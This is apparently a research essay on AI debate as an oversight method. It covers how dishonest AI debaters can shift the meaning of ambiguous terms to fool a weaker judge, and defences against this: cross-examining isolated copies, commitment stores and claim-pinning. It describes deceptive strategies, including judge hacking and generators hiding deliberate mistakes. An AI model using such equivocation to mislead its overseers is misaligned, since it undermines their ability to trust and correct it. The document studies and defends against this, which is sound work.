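None of these studies reports that training produced equivocation, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The mathematics problems offered few ambiguous terms to exploit, and the models that wrote for a single reader never had to defend a claim against a challenge. The researchers were also looking for other things, and a shift in meaning is easy to miss in a transcript.

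### Whether the opponent learns to expose it

Defenders of debate reply that if training makes one debater better at shifting claims, it should also make the other better at pointing this out, because exposing the shift wins debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) state in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this depends on models getting better at refuting arguments as they get better at arguing in general.

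Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic, or was worse, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the generator. They also told some generators to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. During training, these generators went back to solving the problems correctly despite the instruction, apparently because that was the easier way to win. But another experiment they cite found that training the critic added little to the benefit of having one, so it isn't settled how much an opponent's learning contributes.

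Before training for persuasion, models may also be slightly less persuasive when they argue insincerely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded four models' views on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Yet when the researchers described the judge's personality and let a model choose its side, it tended to choose the side that would suit the judge. A separate AI evaluator also rated the insincere arguments as better written, particularly for clarity and relevance. Training a model to win debates would reward it for becoming as persuasive when insincere as it is when sincere.

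A harder problem for the reply is that noticing a flaw and convincing a judge of it are different skills. Kenton and colleagues separated the two by training critics with access to the known answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts changed too rarely or were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. OpenAI's honest debaters had similar trouble explaining the iceberg argument to judges.

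In the invented example, training stops rewarding shifts once the judge misses fewer than a third of them. Suppose the judge would miss 80% of shifts unaided, and the opponent's explanation makes the judge notice those shifts half the time. The judge still misses 40%, so training continues to reward shifting. The explanation would have to succeed about 58% of the time to change that. But the opponent's own training rewards explaining the shift only if that wins more often than the alternatives. If the judge finds such explanations tedious or confusing, the opponent would learn to drop them and try something else, such as an ambiguous claim of its own.

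## Cross-examination of separate copies of a debater

OpenAI's honest debaters could see what was wrong with the iceberg argument, but couldn't explain it briefly enough to convince a judge reliably. Barnes and colleagues responded with a rule that moves most of the clarifying out of the debate. In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, and the copy can't see anything said after that point.

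A separate copy of a debater can't adjust its answers to fit earlier questions, as a witness in court can, because it doesn't remember them. Barnes told Filan that saving copies was one reason their version of debate felt much more promising, and that nobody can do it with people. It is easy with a language model, because the model responds to whatever text it is given. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that removing earlier messages from that text has the same effect as running a separate copy.

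### How the questioning works

OpenAI's rules allowed either side to cross-examine the other:

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The opponent's copy starts from the moment just after the opponent wrote that text, so it knows nothing of any later objection.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, out of the judge's sight.
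4. The debater can put the same question to several fresh copies, perhaps ten, and pick which answer to keep.
5. The debater decides what to attack. If an answer would help, the debater can show it to the judge together with the question, in place of an argument.

Suppose the garden-spray seller is an AI debater that has just made two claims: the spray is safe, and if it is safe, the dog can go out. The honest debater asks a separate copy of that debater, "Does 'safe' mean legal to sell, or harmless to dogs?" The copy has to choose a meaning before the honest debater attacks either claim.

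The judge reads the exchange only if the honest debater quotes it. A full-length question and answer total 400 characters, more than the 250 allowed for an argument, but many definitions are shorter. The rules also let a debater question a copy about an earlier answer. If the seller's copy says that "safe" means posing no unreasonable risk, the honest debater can ask what counts as unreasonable without the judge having to follow the whole conversation.

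### Why both kinds of answer help the honest side

According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination leaves the dishonest debater with two bad options. If its copies always give the same answer, the claim has one reading, and part of the argument fails on that reading. If they give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

| What the copies answer | What the honest debater does |
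|---|---|
| "Safe" means legal to sell | Attacks the step from "safe" to letting the dog out |
| "Safe" means harmless to dogs | Attacks the claim that the spray is safe |
| Some give one meaning, some the other | Shows the judge both answers |
| They avoid the question | Rephrases it, then shows the judge the evasion |

The same method applies to the iceberg, where the question is whether its displacement includes the air. In each case the judge reads a definition and checks one statement against it, instead of having to work out that a word has changed its meaning between rounds.

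Repeating the question makes it hard to get away with mixed answers. If each copy independently gives one answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, then k questions produce at least one contradiction with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.7 and five questions, this is 1 − 0.168 − 0.002, or about 83%.

| Chance of the more common answer | Contradiction within 5 questions | Contradiction within 10 questions |
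|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 70% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% |

A debater whose copies agree 99% of the time will rarely contradict itself under questioning. But the honest debater then knows which reading to attack and can quote the copies' answers as evidence of it. If the dishonest debater later relies on the other reading, the quotation contradicts its new claim.

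Barnes and colleagues also expect that debaters can use cross-examination to make each other take positions before the main debate, and that the judge can treat anything both sides accept as settled. They think it could also expose path-dependent lying. For example, a debater might defend a machine that supposedly produces endless electricity, while a copy with no knowledge of that argument says such machines are impossible.

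### The prime-number debate

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. After one round, the dispute has narrowed to the numbers up to 10. The dishonest debater claims that five of these are prime, and the honest debater says four are: 2, 3, 5 and 7.

The dishonest debater splits its claimed five primes into three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged, it can list 2, 3 and 5 for the first group and 5 and 7 for the second. This counts 5 twice, but each list looks correct by itself because "between" may or may not include the endpoints.

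| Where 5 belongs | "Three between 0 and 5" | "Two between 5 and 10" | Do the groups cover each number once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | True | False, only 7 | Yes |
| Second group only | False, only 2 and 3 | True | Yes |
| Both groups | True | True | No, 5 appears twice |
| Neither group | False | False | No, 5 is missing |

Every row has a fault, so the dishonest debater must avoid settling on one. Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality symbols. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then challenges the claim that this range contains two primes and shows the judge the definition. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, and 7 is the only prime among them.

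If the copy had included 5 in both ranges, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. In an example this simple, the honest debater could also have objected to the word "between" in the open debate. Cross-examination matters more when an argument contains many ambiguous words and the judge has no time to hear each one defined.

### A computation too large to describe

Cross-examination also has theoretical support. Barnes and colleagues report that it expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE, the memory-limited class in Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal, to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes PSPACE, and researchers believe it is much larger.

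In one example, a computation's states are too long for the judge to read, so a debater defending a false final state has to summarise the halfway state instead of writing it out in full.

Ordinary questions solve this problem in the first round. In the example, exactly one halfway state follows from the known starting point and exactly one leads to the false ending, so they differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for that bit. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first.

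After another round or two, the debaters are arguing about a stretch of the computation whose beginning, middle and end are all summaries. Each summary may fit exponentially many states, so no practical number of ordinary questions will then locate the error.

The dishonest debater is like a player in a guessing game who never chooses a secret word and answers each question so that some word still fits. The answers never contradict each other, so rereading them doesn't reveal this. But if the guesser could go back to the start of the game several times and ask for the word each time, a player who hadn't chosen one would probably name different words.

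Isolated copies make this possible:

1. The honest debater works out how a copy from the start of the debate would answer any question of the form "What is bit i of the state at step k?"
2. If the copies usually give the same answer to each question, their answers define a complete history of the computation, even though nobody writes it down.
3. That history ends in a false state, so it must contain an incorrect step. The debaters keep halving until they reach it.
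4. One step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater gives the bits from its own history, the judge can see that the step is wrong.
5. If it changes a bit to make the step look right, the honest debater asks fresh copies about that bit and shows the judge an answer that contradicts the new one.

The argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the honest debater knows how the copies would answer questions about far more bits than anyone could ask about. It therefore gives a reason to expect isolated copies to help with ambiguity, but doesn't show that a real language model can find the faulty step.

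### Suspects in separate rooms

Computer scientists studied isolated witnesses long before AI debate. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) considers two provers who try to convince a verifier that has much less computing power. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions start. The paper compares them to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi and are then questioned in separate rooms.

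Ben-Or and colleagues left open whether two provers could prove more than a single prover can. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that two provers can convince a verifier of exactly the problems in NEXP, while a single prover can do so only for those in PSPACE. They attribute the apparent difference to the fact that a single prover, unlike a proof written in advance, can adapt its answers to earlier questions.

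A verifier can question two separate provers instead of checking a written proof. The verifier asks the first prover all the questions, say 100 of them, then asks the second prover, who has not heard any of them, one chosen at random. If the first prover adapted any answer to the surrounding questions, there is at least a 1 in 100 chance that the two will disagree. Repeating the procedure 500 times leaves less than a 1% chance of missing the deception.

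Cross-examination still works if a dishonest debater's copies have learned to give the same precise definition every time. Answers that never change are equivalent to a written proof, so the claim has the fixed meaning that the honest debater needs.

Debates are harder to analyse than these proofs for two reasons. The verifier in a proof asks random questions, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's skill, while a debate judge relies on the honest debater to ask about the right word. Computers can also compare two answers in a proof exactly, but in a debate somebody has to decide whether "approved for sale" and "meets the legal requirements" are the same answer.

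### What later theory means by cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper credits Barnes and Christiano with introducing cross-examination, but aims for a more practical result, in which an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The paper's definition lets both debaters and the judge question independent copies of either debater that can't communicate with each other, and lets the judge read only selected parts of the debate.

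Their simplest protocol lets the judge read selectively but doesn't involve questioning copies of a debater. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" to mean this kind of spot check. It shows that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed gate and three for its output and two inputs. But each gate's output is a 0 or a 1 and can be interpreted in only one way, so the result doesn't show that judges can resolve disputes about what a sentence means.

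In another protocol from the 2023 paper, for tasks where people's judgements vary, debaters do question copies of each other, but to get random numbers instead of definitions. At each step, one debater estimates the probability of an outcome, and the protocol draws an outcome at random. To stop either side from rigging the draw, each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from an isolated copy of the other. The protocol adds the two numbers and subtracts 1 if the total exceeds 1. For example, 0.62 and 0.75 give 0.37. The result is random as long as one side picks its number at random and independently of the other.

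An example in the paper shows another way to handle a vague phrase. A researcher wants an AI to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with "clear methodological flaws". One debater excludes a study and estimates a three-quarters chance that a person would say it has such a flaw. If the opponent disputes the estimate, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

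Neither debater chooses what "clear methodological flaw" means, so neither can shift its meaning. But the raters may disagree about what it means. If a quarter of them think the phrase covers only fraud, the estimate of three quarters could be accurate, and the researcher still wouldn't know which meaning the review had used.

The number of ratings needed to settle one dispute doesn't grow with the length of the task, but the paper's formula puts it at about 20 million if errors in human judgement affect the final answer at most one for one. The proof is about how the number grows, and a practical system would have to use far fewer ratings.

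This protocol also tolerates small errors in a debater's estimates. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can bias many estimates slightly in a chosen direction and still win. They propose checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, because each estimate can look acceptable on its own.

### Playing the game with people

OpenAI's debaters were people, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes for copying.

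In good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the round the question was about. The opponent confirms the answer, and both sides continue from there. If the seller unexpectedly says that "safe" only meant legal, the friend can go back and attack a different step. When a debate ends without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, which has much the same effect as fixing those answers in advance.

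This depends on the debaters cooperating. A debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back, and in the worst case the debate could take exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues accept this because they only want to simulate what AI debaters would do, and they think it is reasonable to assume good faith in a simulation. But assuming good faith removes some of the pressure to cheat that the experiments are meant to study.

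The other version uses teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate, writing notes about what they mean that the judge can't see. Suppose the friend suspects that the seller has adapted an answer to suit the later debate:

1. The seller's partner reads the debate and notes only up to the point that the question is about, and answers the same question.
2. The friend's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who gave which.
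3. The friend's partner guesses which answer came from the seller's partner. If the guess is right, the friend's team wins.

If the seller has changed the meaning of "safe" to escape an objection, the two answers should differ recognisably. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they described it, and they expected it to need work.

Deciding a challenge by a single guess has a serious flaw, because a random guess is right half the time. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of convincing the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by making a groundless challenge. That would make it impossible to reach OpenAI's target of 90% correct verdicts. Requiring five correct guesses on separate questions would cut the chance of winning by luck to about 3%, but a partner who could spot a real change 90% of the time would then succeed in only 59% of justified challenges.

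Writing style could also give the answer away. If the seller's partner writes "canine" where the seller writes "dog", the friend's partner may guess correctly even though the meaning hasn't changed. Under a simpler rule, the organisers would ask a yes-or-no question, and a team would lose if its members disagreed. But a team could beat this rule by agreeing to always say yes, unless the organisers sometimes reversed the question.

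### Ways it could fail

Barnes and colleagues thought that a dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably through a mixture of evasion and inconsistency. A copy might reply that a question is badly framed and has no true or false answer. They responded that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to use it later, because the opponent can quote the refusal.

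This works well against the spray seller, whose argument depends on the claim that the spray is safe. It is less convincing when the question is badly framed, since an honest debater would give the same reply. A judge who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to tell an honest reply from an evasive one, as happened in the iceberg debate about varying density. Cross-examination lets the honest debater try several wordings without adding to the judge's work, but the judge may still have to decide whether the refusal is reasonable.

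Dishonest debaters can also exploit the rule by asking abstruse questions. Two honest copies might disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, because they interpret "sound" differently. The problem is worse if the dishonest debater can choose which answers to show the judge. If an honest debater's copies misstate something in 2% of their answers, a dishonest debater who asks 20 questions ten times each has a 98% chance of getting at least one misstatement. Showing the judge all ten answers to a question would make it clear when a misstatement was an exception. The judge should also ask whether the argument depends on the disputed point, although answering that requires some of the understanding that cross-examination is supposed to make unnecessary.

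Copies can't communicate, but they have had the same training and may have learned the same habits. This helps the honest debater if they all learned to give one precise definition, but if they all learned to be vague in the same way, repeated questions won't produce a contradiction. A copy might also guess from the wording of a question which part of the argument is under attack. This matters little if the honest debater asks before deciding what to attack, because neither reading of the ambiguous term protects the whole argument. But if the honest debater has already committed to an attack, the copy can choose the reading that defeats it.

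Training might not settle on a stable strategy either. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree with one another but the opponent can't predict them, yet the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves and can't coordinate in secret. If one team always plays rock, the other can predict this and play paper, so the first team would do better to switch to scissors. Choosing among the three moves at random doesn't help, because teammates would then match only a third of the time.

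Barnes and colleagues therefore think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that neither side would want to change. In training, debaters might keep changing how they define terms without becoming more honest. This weakens the argument that optimal play leads to the truth, though a method can improve debates without an equilibrium.

Copies of a debater don't necessarily know everything the other knows, but the argument about huge computations also assumes that they do. If two identical people raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on their own and wouldn't know how far the other had got. One suggested solution is for the debaters to share activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) as well as trained weights. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, one model played both sides but reasoned separately for each, so the two sides didn't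 share activations.

In simple cases, the honest debater doesn't have to predict what the seller's copy means by "safe", because one question is enough to find out. The assumption that the honest debater can predict such meanings becomes essential when an argument has too many details to ask about. Barnes and colleagues call their case for these harder ambiguities "hand-wavy", so the evidence for cross-examination is strongest where a few questions can establish the meaning.

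### Whether anyone has tested it

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they didn't publish a comparison of debates with and without it. Later experiments have let judges or opponents question a debater, but that debater could see the whole conversation. No published experiment appears to have tested isolated copies of a debater in debates between language models. In conference slides about their theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed experiments on debates with language models as future work.

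Removing later messages from a model's context and asking it a short question takes few resources and doesn't require training a new model, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the lack of tests.

The closest evidence comes from people questioning a language model directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that many of the participants who did well asked targeted questions until the model contradicted itself, which showed them where it was likely to be wrong. This supports the idea that questions can expose errors, but it doesn't show whether isolating a copy would expose more. *Confirmation bias* also warns that looking only for contradictions would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. Isolating a copy could help against a deceiver that stays consistent only by keeping track of the conversation, but not against a model that gives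 the same wrong answer every time.

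## Written commitments and fixed definitions

Cross-examination clarifies what a debater meant by something it has already written. Debaters could also keep a commitment record as they go, which is a running list of what each speaker has asserted, conceded or withdrawn. Philosophers worked out rules for such records decades before anyone proposed AI debate. These records help expose contradictions, but a debater who shifts a claim may never explicitly contradict itself.

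### Hamblin's dialogue games

*Fallacies* (Hamblin, 1970) treats argument as a two-player game with rules about what each player may say next. For example, a player asked "Is it the case that p?" must assert p, deny it or admit to being unsure. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, draws on his time in Hamblin's seminar to argue that Hamblin discussed fallacies mainly to show that hard questions about logic become manageable when people treat them as questions about dialogue.

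Each player has a record, which Hamblin called a commitment store, of what the player has said or accepted, whatever the player privately believes. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, compare it to a slate that anyone can read. This suits computers, because a machine can take part without anyone having to decide whether it has beliefs. The judge of an AI debate could hold a debater to what it has said without knowing what goes on inside the model.

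### Five moves and what they change

In 1979 Mackenzie designed a game of this kind called DC. A player can assert or withdraw a statement, ask whether a statement is true, challenge the other player to support it, or demand that the other player resolve an inconsistency. An assertion goes onto both players' records, and a player who disagrees has to say so.

In *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003) tested DC by having two computer programs debate capital punishment. The programs chose their moves at random, which can expose faults that sensible players would never encounter. In four debates they made 258 moves that the rules allowed, and the researchers judged 19 of these fallacious. A software referee intervened 35 times, and 24 of its rulings were inappropriate.

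One fault came from treating silence as agreement. When Simon asserted that capital punishment was acceptable and Chris asserted that it wasn't, both statements went onto both records. Simon could then demand that Chris resolve a contradiction Chris had never uttered. The revised game, DE, divides each record into assertions, which a player must defend if challenged, and concessions, which the player only did not dispute. Asserting something also removes any concession of its opposite from the speaker's record.

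The table applies DE's rules to a conversation between the garden-spray seller and the shopper's friend. A stands for "the spray is safe" and B for "the spray is approved for sale".

| Turn | Move | Seller's record | Friend's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friend asks whether A is true | Empty | Empty |
| 2 | Seller asserts A | Asserts A | Concedes A |
| 3 | Friend challenges A: "Why is it safe?" | Asserts A | Empty |
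| 4 | Seller answers with B | Asserts A, B, "if B then A" | Concedes B, "if B then A" |
| 5 | Friend withdraws "if B then A" | Asserts A, B, "if B then A" | Concedes B |
| 6 | Seller withdraws A | Asserts B, "if B then A" | Concedes B |
| 7 | Friend demands that the seller resolve this | Asserts B, "if B then A" | Concedes B |
| 8 | Seller asserts A again | Asserts A, B, "if B then A" | Concedes A, B |

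When the friend challenges A at turn 3, A comes off the friend's record, because someone who asks for support hasn't yet accepted the claim. The seller's answer adds a reason and the step from that reason to A, and the friend rejects the step. At turn 6 the seller tries to back away from A while keeping everything that implies it. The friend can point to the record, and the seller must either give up one of the reasons or assert A again.

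### What a withdrawal should cost

Players sometimes have good reason to take a claim back. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) explains that a discussion succeeds only when one side gives up its claim or the other gives up its doubt. A person who never retracts anything, even when faced with good arguments, is hardly reasonable. But one of Hamblin's games lets both players keep withdrawing statements indefinitely, so neither can build an argument on what the other has said.

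Krabbe's answer, based on his work with Douglas Walton, is to allow many withdrawals but attach consequences to them:

- A player who withdraws the main claim loses the dispute about it.
- A player who withdraws a reason also gives up the reasons that only worked together with it, and any support offered for it.
- A player who withdraws something that both sides normally presume must justify doing so.
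- Neither player can withdraw a principle that both agreed to treat as fixed for the whole discussion.

In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will last, because John told him that the almanac says so. Olga asks whether the almanac is reliable, and Peter withdraws it and cites the weather reports instead. John's word was only useful if the almanac was reliable, so Peter is no longer relying on that either, and Olga would be wasting her time if she now questioned John's honesty.

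This rule could catch a seller who shifts claims. If the seller stops claiming that the spray is harmless to dogs, the advice to let the dog out should immediately lose its support. A seller who is honestly clarifying the claim loses that support too, and has no reason to object. But the rule works only if the record shows that the advice rested on the claim "harmless to dogs", and a record of the seller's sentences shows only the word "safe".

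### Why the record needs meanings

Suppose the conversation in the table continues. The seller adds, "If the spray is safe, the dog can go out," and the friend doesn't object. Both premises are now on the friend's record, so if the friend rejects the conclusion, the seller can demand that the friend resolve the inconsistency. The friend would have to withdraw one of the premises, and withdrawing either looks unreasonable because each is true on one reading of "safe". The friend then appears inconsistent, although the seller caused the problem by using "safe" in two senses.

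Simon and Chris drew their statements from a prepared list and treated each one as a fixed unit, so no statement could change its meaning between turns. Yuan and colleagues looked for several fallacies in DE's debates, but equivocation wasn't one of them.

Hamblin regarded an accusation of equivocation as a point of order, an objection about procedure rather than the subject of the argument. According to Macagno (2011), in *The Presumptions of Meaning*, Hamblin thought that people presume a word keeps its meaning much as a court presumes innocence, so anyone who alleges a change has to produce evidence. Without this kind of presumption, speakers would have to define every word before they could say anything. But a listener who doesn't know that a word has a second meaning won't raise the objection, and Macagno considers equivocation most dangerous in that situation.

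A record of commitments can work better if it specifies what the speaker means by each statement. When a speaker rewords an ambiguous argument, van Laar's rules replace everything in the speaker's record with the precise versions of the reasons, including each "if... then" step. The friend's record then can't contain a premise about legality that passes for one about dogs. But the procedure starts only when a critic notices the ambiguity, and by then the judge may have accepted half the argument.

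### Pinning a claim before the argument starts

In claim-pinning, the debater making a claim writes down a definition of its important term, decides a borderline case, and states what would refute the claim, all before anyone argues for or against it. No experiment with AI debaters appears to have tested this, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about how arguments work.

In 2011, President Obama's administration argued that American military operations in Libya didn't need authorisation from Congress because they weren't "hostilities". Macagno treats this as equivocation. Congress could accept the conclusion if "hostilities" meant any act of warfare, but the operations included bombing, which is hard to exclude from that definition. Macagno finds that the administration's letter to Congress used a narrower meaning, limited to interventions with ground troops, sustained fighting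 and exchanges of fire. He says the attempt failed because Congress and the military couldn't accept that meaning.

Two debaters could pin the claim like this:

1. **Write out the argument.** The operations aren't hostilities. If they aren't hostilities, the President doesn't need authorisation.
2. **Define the term.** The administration's side writes that "hostilities" means sustained fighting by ground troops who are exchanging fire with an enemy.
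3. **Decide a borderline case.** The other side picks one: aircraft bomb a military base and nobody shoots back. The administration's side must say whether this counts. Under its definition, it doesn't.
4. **State what would refute the claim.** Proof that American ground troops were in a sustained firefight would refute it. Proof of more bombing raids would not.
5. **Put the definition into every line.** The second premise now reads: if no ground troops are in sustained fighting, the President can order bombing without authorisation.

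The first premise is now easy to check, and the second is the obvious one to dispute. The administration's side may still win, since there could be good legal arguments for the second premise, but it has to make them. It can no longer rely on the judge to take "no hostilities" to mean "no acts of war". If it later says that America isn't fighting in Libya in any sense, its opponent can quote the answer about the bombing raid.

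The borderline case probably helps the judge more than the definition does, because a reader can miss what a word like "sustained" leaves out but will understand an example like a bombing raid. The opponent should choose the case, since a debater who picks its own will choose one that doesn't weaken its argument. The opponent should also choose before revealing which premise it plans to attack. The debaters could also put the case to a separate copy of the model, as in cross-examination.

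A court can rule on what a term means. In van Laar's imagined exchange about the man who pushed his car, the judge rules that "drive" has its wide sense in the relevant articles of law, so the lawyer must accept that sense in both premises. A debate judge who knows less than the debaters can't safely rule on what a term ought to mean. Claim-pinning requires less of the judge because it settles only what the debater is claiming. The debaters can still argue about whether the law uses "hostilities" in the same sense.

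### Whether dialogue rules restrain persuasion

Strict rules about challenges, withdrawals and contradictions might make a debater less able to persuade people. The closest evidence comes from de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, who gave GPT-4 Turbo a version of DE as written instructions. Of the 51 debates they collected, 28 were between people and the model with these instructions, 10 were between people and an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and 13 were between AI systems. The human participants chose their own topics, preferably ones they had strong opinions about, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

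Of the people who debated the model with DE rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% of those who debated ChatGPT. These figures are too small to support a strong conclusion. Eleven per cent of 28 people is about three, and 3% of ten is less than one, so the 3% can't be a simple share of ten participants. People also conceded in 10 of the 28 debates with DE rules and in one of the 10 with ChatGPT, but chance could well produce that gap too.

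De Wynter and Yuan told the model with DE rules to persuade the user to change their view, but their opening message asked ChatGPT to help the user get better at debate. Any extra persuasion could have come from this difference in instructions rather than from the rules. The results therefore don't show that dialogue rules make a model more persuasive, but they also don't suggest that the rules restrain it.

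This version of DE didn't keep claims fixed either. The model had to identify the statement in dispute afresh each turn, and its instructions included a warning that the statement might change and expand. The model therefore kept the record itself and could revise the most important entry, the statement in dispute. This arrangement would make it easier for a debater to shift its claims. The study didn't test equivocation, and an experiment that did would need someone other than the model to keep the record.

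Another risk is that a persuasive model can unsettle someone whose position is sound by demanding that they resolve a contradiction, which DE allows. One participant thought the model was trying to make them contradict themselves, or at least believe that they had. Others described it as bullying or said it made them feel they had to be wrong. But some participants valued the model's follow-up questions because these made them examine their own reasons.

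### Checking a record automatically

A long debate could produce hundreds of entries, too many for a judge to compare by hand. A program could search the record for shifts instead. Researchers have built benchmarks that test how well models recognise bad arguments. One of these, *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), combines several earlier collections and includes 200 hand-labelled texts containing 260 fallacies.

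MAFALDA's annotators mark the smallest run of consecutive sentences that contains an argument's premises and conclusion. This works for errors that fit into a short passage, such as an equivocation within a single paragraph. But in a debate, the seller might call the spray safe in the first round, defend its legality in the third and recommend letting the dog out in the sixth. The smallest run containing all three statements would be most of the debate, so marking it would help a judge very little. A useful checker would have to report two or three separate sentences and identify the word whose meaning changed between them.

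People also disagree about which label is right. Helwe and colleagues discuss the argument that a candidate will win the next primary election because he won the last one. An annotator could say that the argument invents a cause or that it oversimplifies a real one, and the benchmark accepts either answer. Labels also depend on what the reader knows or believes. A warning that people will catch Covid-19 unless they use disinfectant looks reasonable to someone who thinks contaminated surfaces spread the disease, but like scaremongering to someone who thinks they don't. Someone who has never heard of dogs falling ill from treated grass may see only one meaning in "safe".

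Older models did poorly on such tests. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) tested GPT-4 on sorting arguments from the LOGIC collection into 13 types of fallacy. GPT-4 was right 40% of the time, and 49% when the prompt included questions about possible counterarguments, the reasoning and the speaker's goal. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples reached 80%, so GPT-4 may have done poorly partly because it hadn't learned how the collection used its labels. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a checker would work now.

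Models and people also often disagreed on the different task of judging a whole debate. De Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four language models from 2024 and 2025 assess the same transcripts, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| What they assessed | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the arguments | 0.86 | No model averaged above 0.27 across all the criteria |
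| Whether reasons were consistent with each other and the thesis | Part of the 0.86 | 0.61 for the best model |
| Who won | 0.41 | 0.49 for the best model |

The results varied somewhat around the low average. The best model, GPT-4o, came closest to people on whether a speaker's reasons were consistent and relevant, and consistency is the criterion closest to what checking commitment records requires. It agreed with the annotators' combined verdict on who won about as well as they agreed with one another. But using the models as judges is worrying because they picked the second player, who was the AI in debates with people, 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the human annotators.

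Checking pinned claims would be easier for a program than naming a fallacy. The program could take a later sentence, replace the pinned term with its definition, and ask a model whether the debater's argument still works. In the spray example, it would replace "safe" with "legal to sell" in the advice about the dog and find that the advice no longer follows. Each check involves only a few sentences, so a judge can repeat it by hand. However, if debaters were rewarded for passing the check, they would have a reason to learn and exploit the program's mistakes, which would be judge hacking aimed at the program instead of the human judge.

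### Where definitions run out

The words in a definition may also be ambiguous, as OpenAI's researchers found with "displacement". Van Laar limits this regress of definitions with two rules. A critic who has proposed a precise wording can't later complain that it is ambiguous, and neither side can repeat a test of whether a reading fits ordinary usage. The critic can still object to wordings that the speaker introduces, so these rules prevent repetition but don't guarantee that the process ends.

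In practice, the debaters can stop defining terms when the remaining ambiguity makes no difference to the argument. Borderline cases help, because a judge can picture a particular dog on a particular lawn without another definition. But no list of cases covers everything. If the seller defines "safe" to mean that dogs don't fall ill after walking on the dry grass, the definition leaves out a dog that eats the grass. A dishonest debater would look for such gaps, and a debater who knows more than the judge is likely to find them first.

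Fixing a claim's wording early can also penalize a debater for learning something new. An honest debater might define "safe" as never making any dog ill, then discover that one dog in a trial had an allergic reaction. The debater should then amend the claim, but a judge who treats the original wording as binding would count the amendment as a defeat. Training would make this worse if every amendment reduced the debater's reward, because debaters would learn to write vague claims, which seldom need amending.

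Unlimited amendments would bring back the original problem, so Krabbe's idea of attaching a burden to withdrawals is useful again. A debater could change a pin at any time, but the new wording would replace the old one everywhere, and the debater would have to support each affected conclusion again. The honest debater could do this easily, since a spray that made one dog in a large trial ill may still be safe enough for the shopper's dog. The seller who retreats to "legal to sell" would have nothing left to support the advice.

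Krabbe and Walton also describe a strict discussion inside a more permissive one. Neither side can withdraw anything during the strict part. The loser must concede the disputed point, and can retract that concession later only by also giving up one of the premises that led to the loss. A recursive debate could use this arrangement by fixing all pins during a round and allowing amendments between rounds. The amendments would have to apply to earlier rounds too. Otherwise the seller could amend "safe" to "legal to sell", win a round on that reading, and then use the win to support an earlier argument about dogs.

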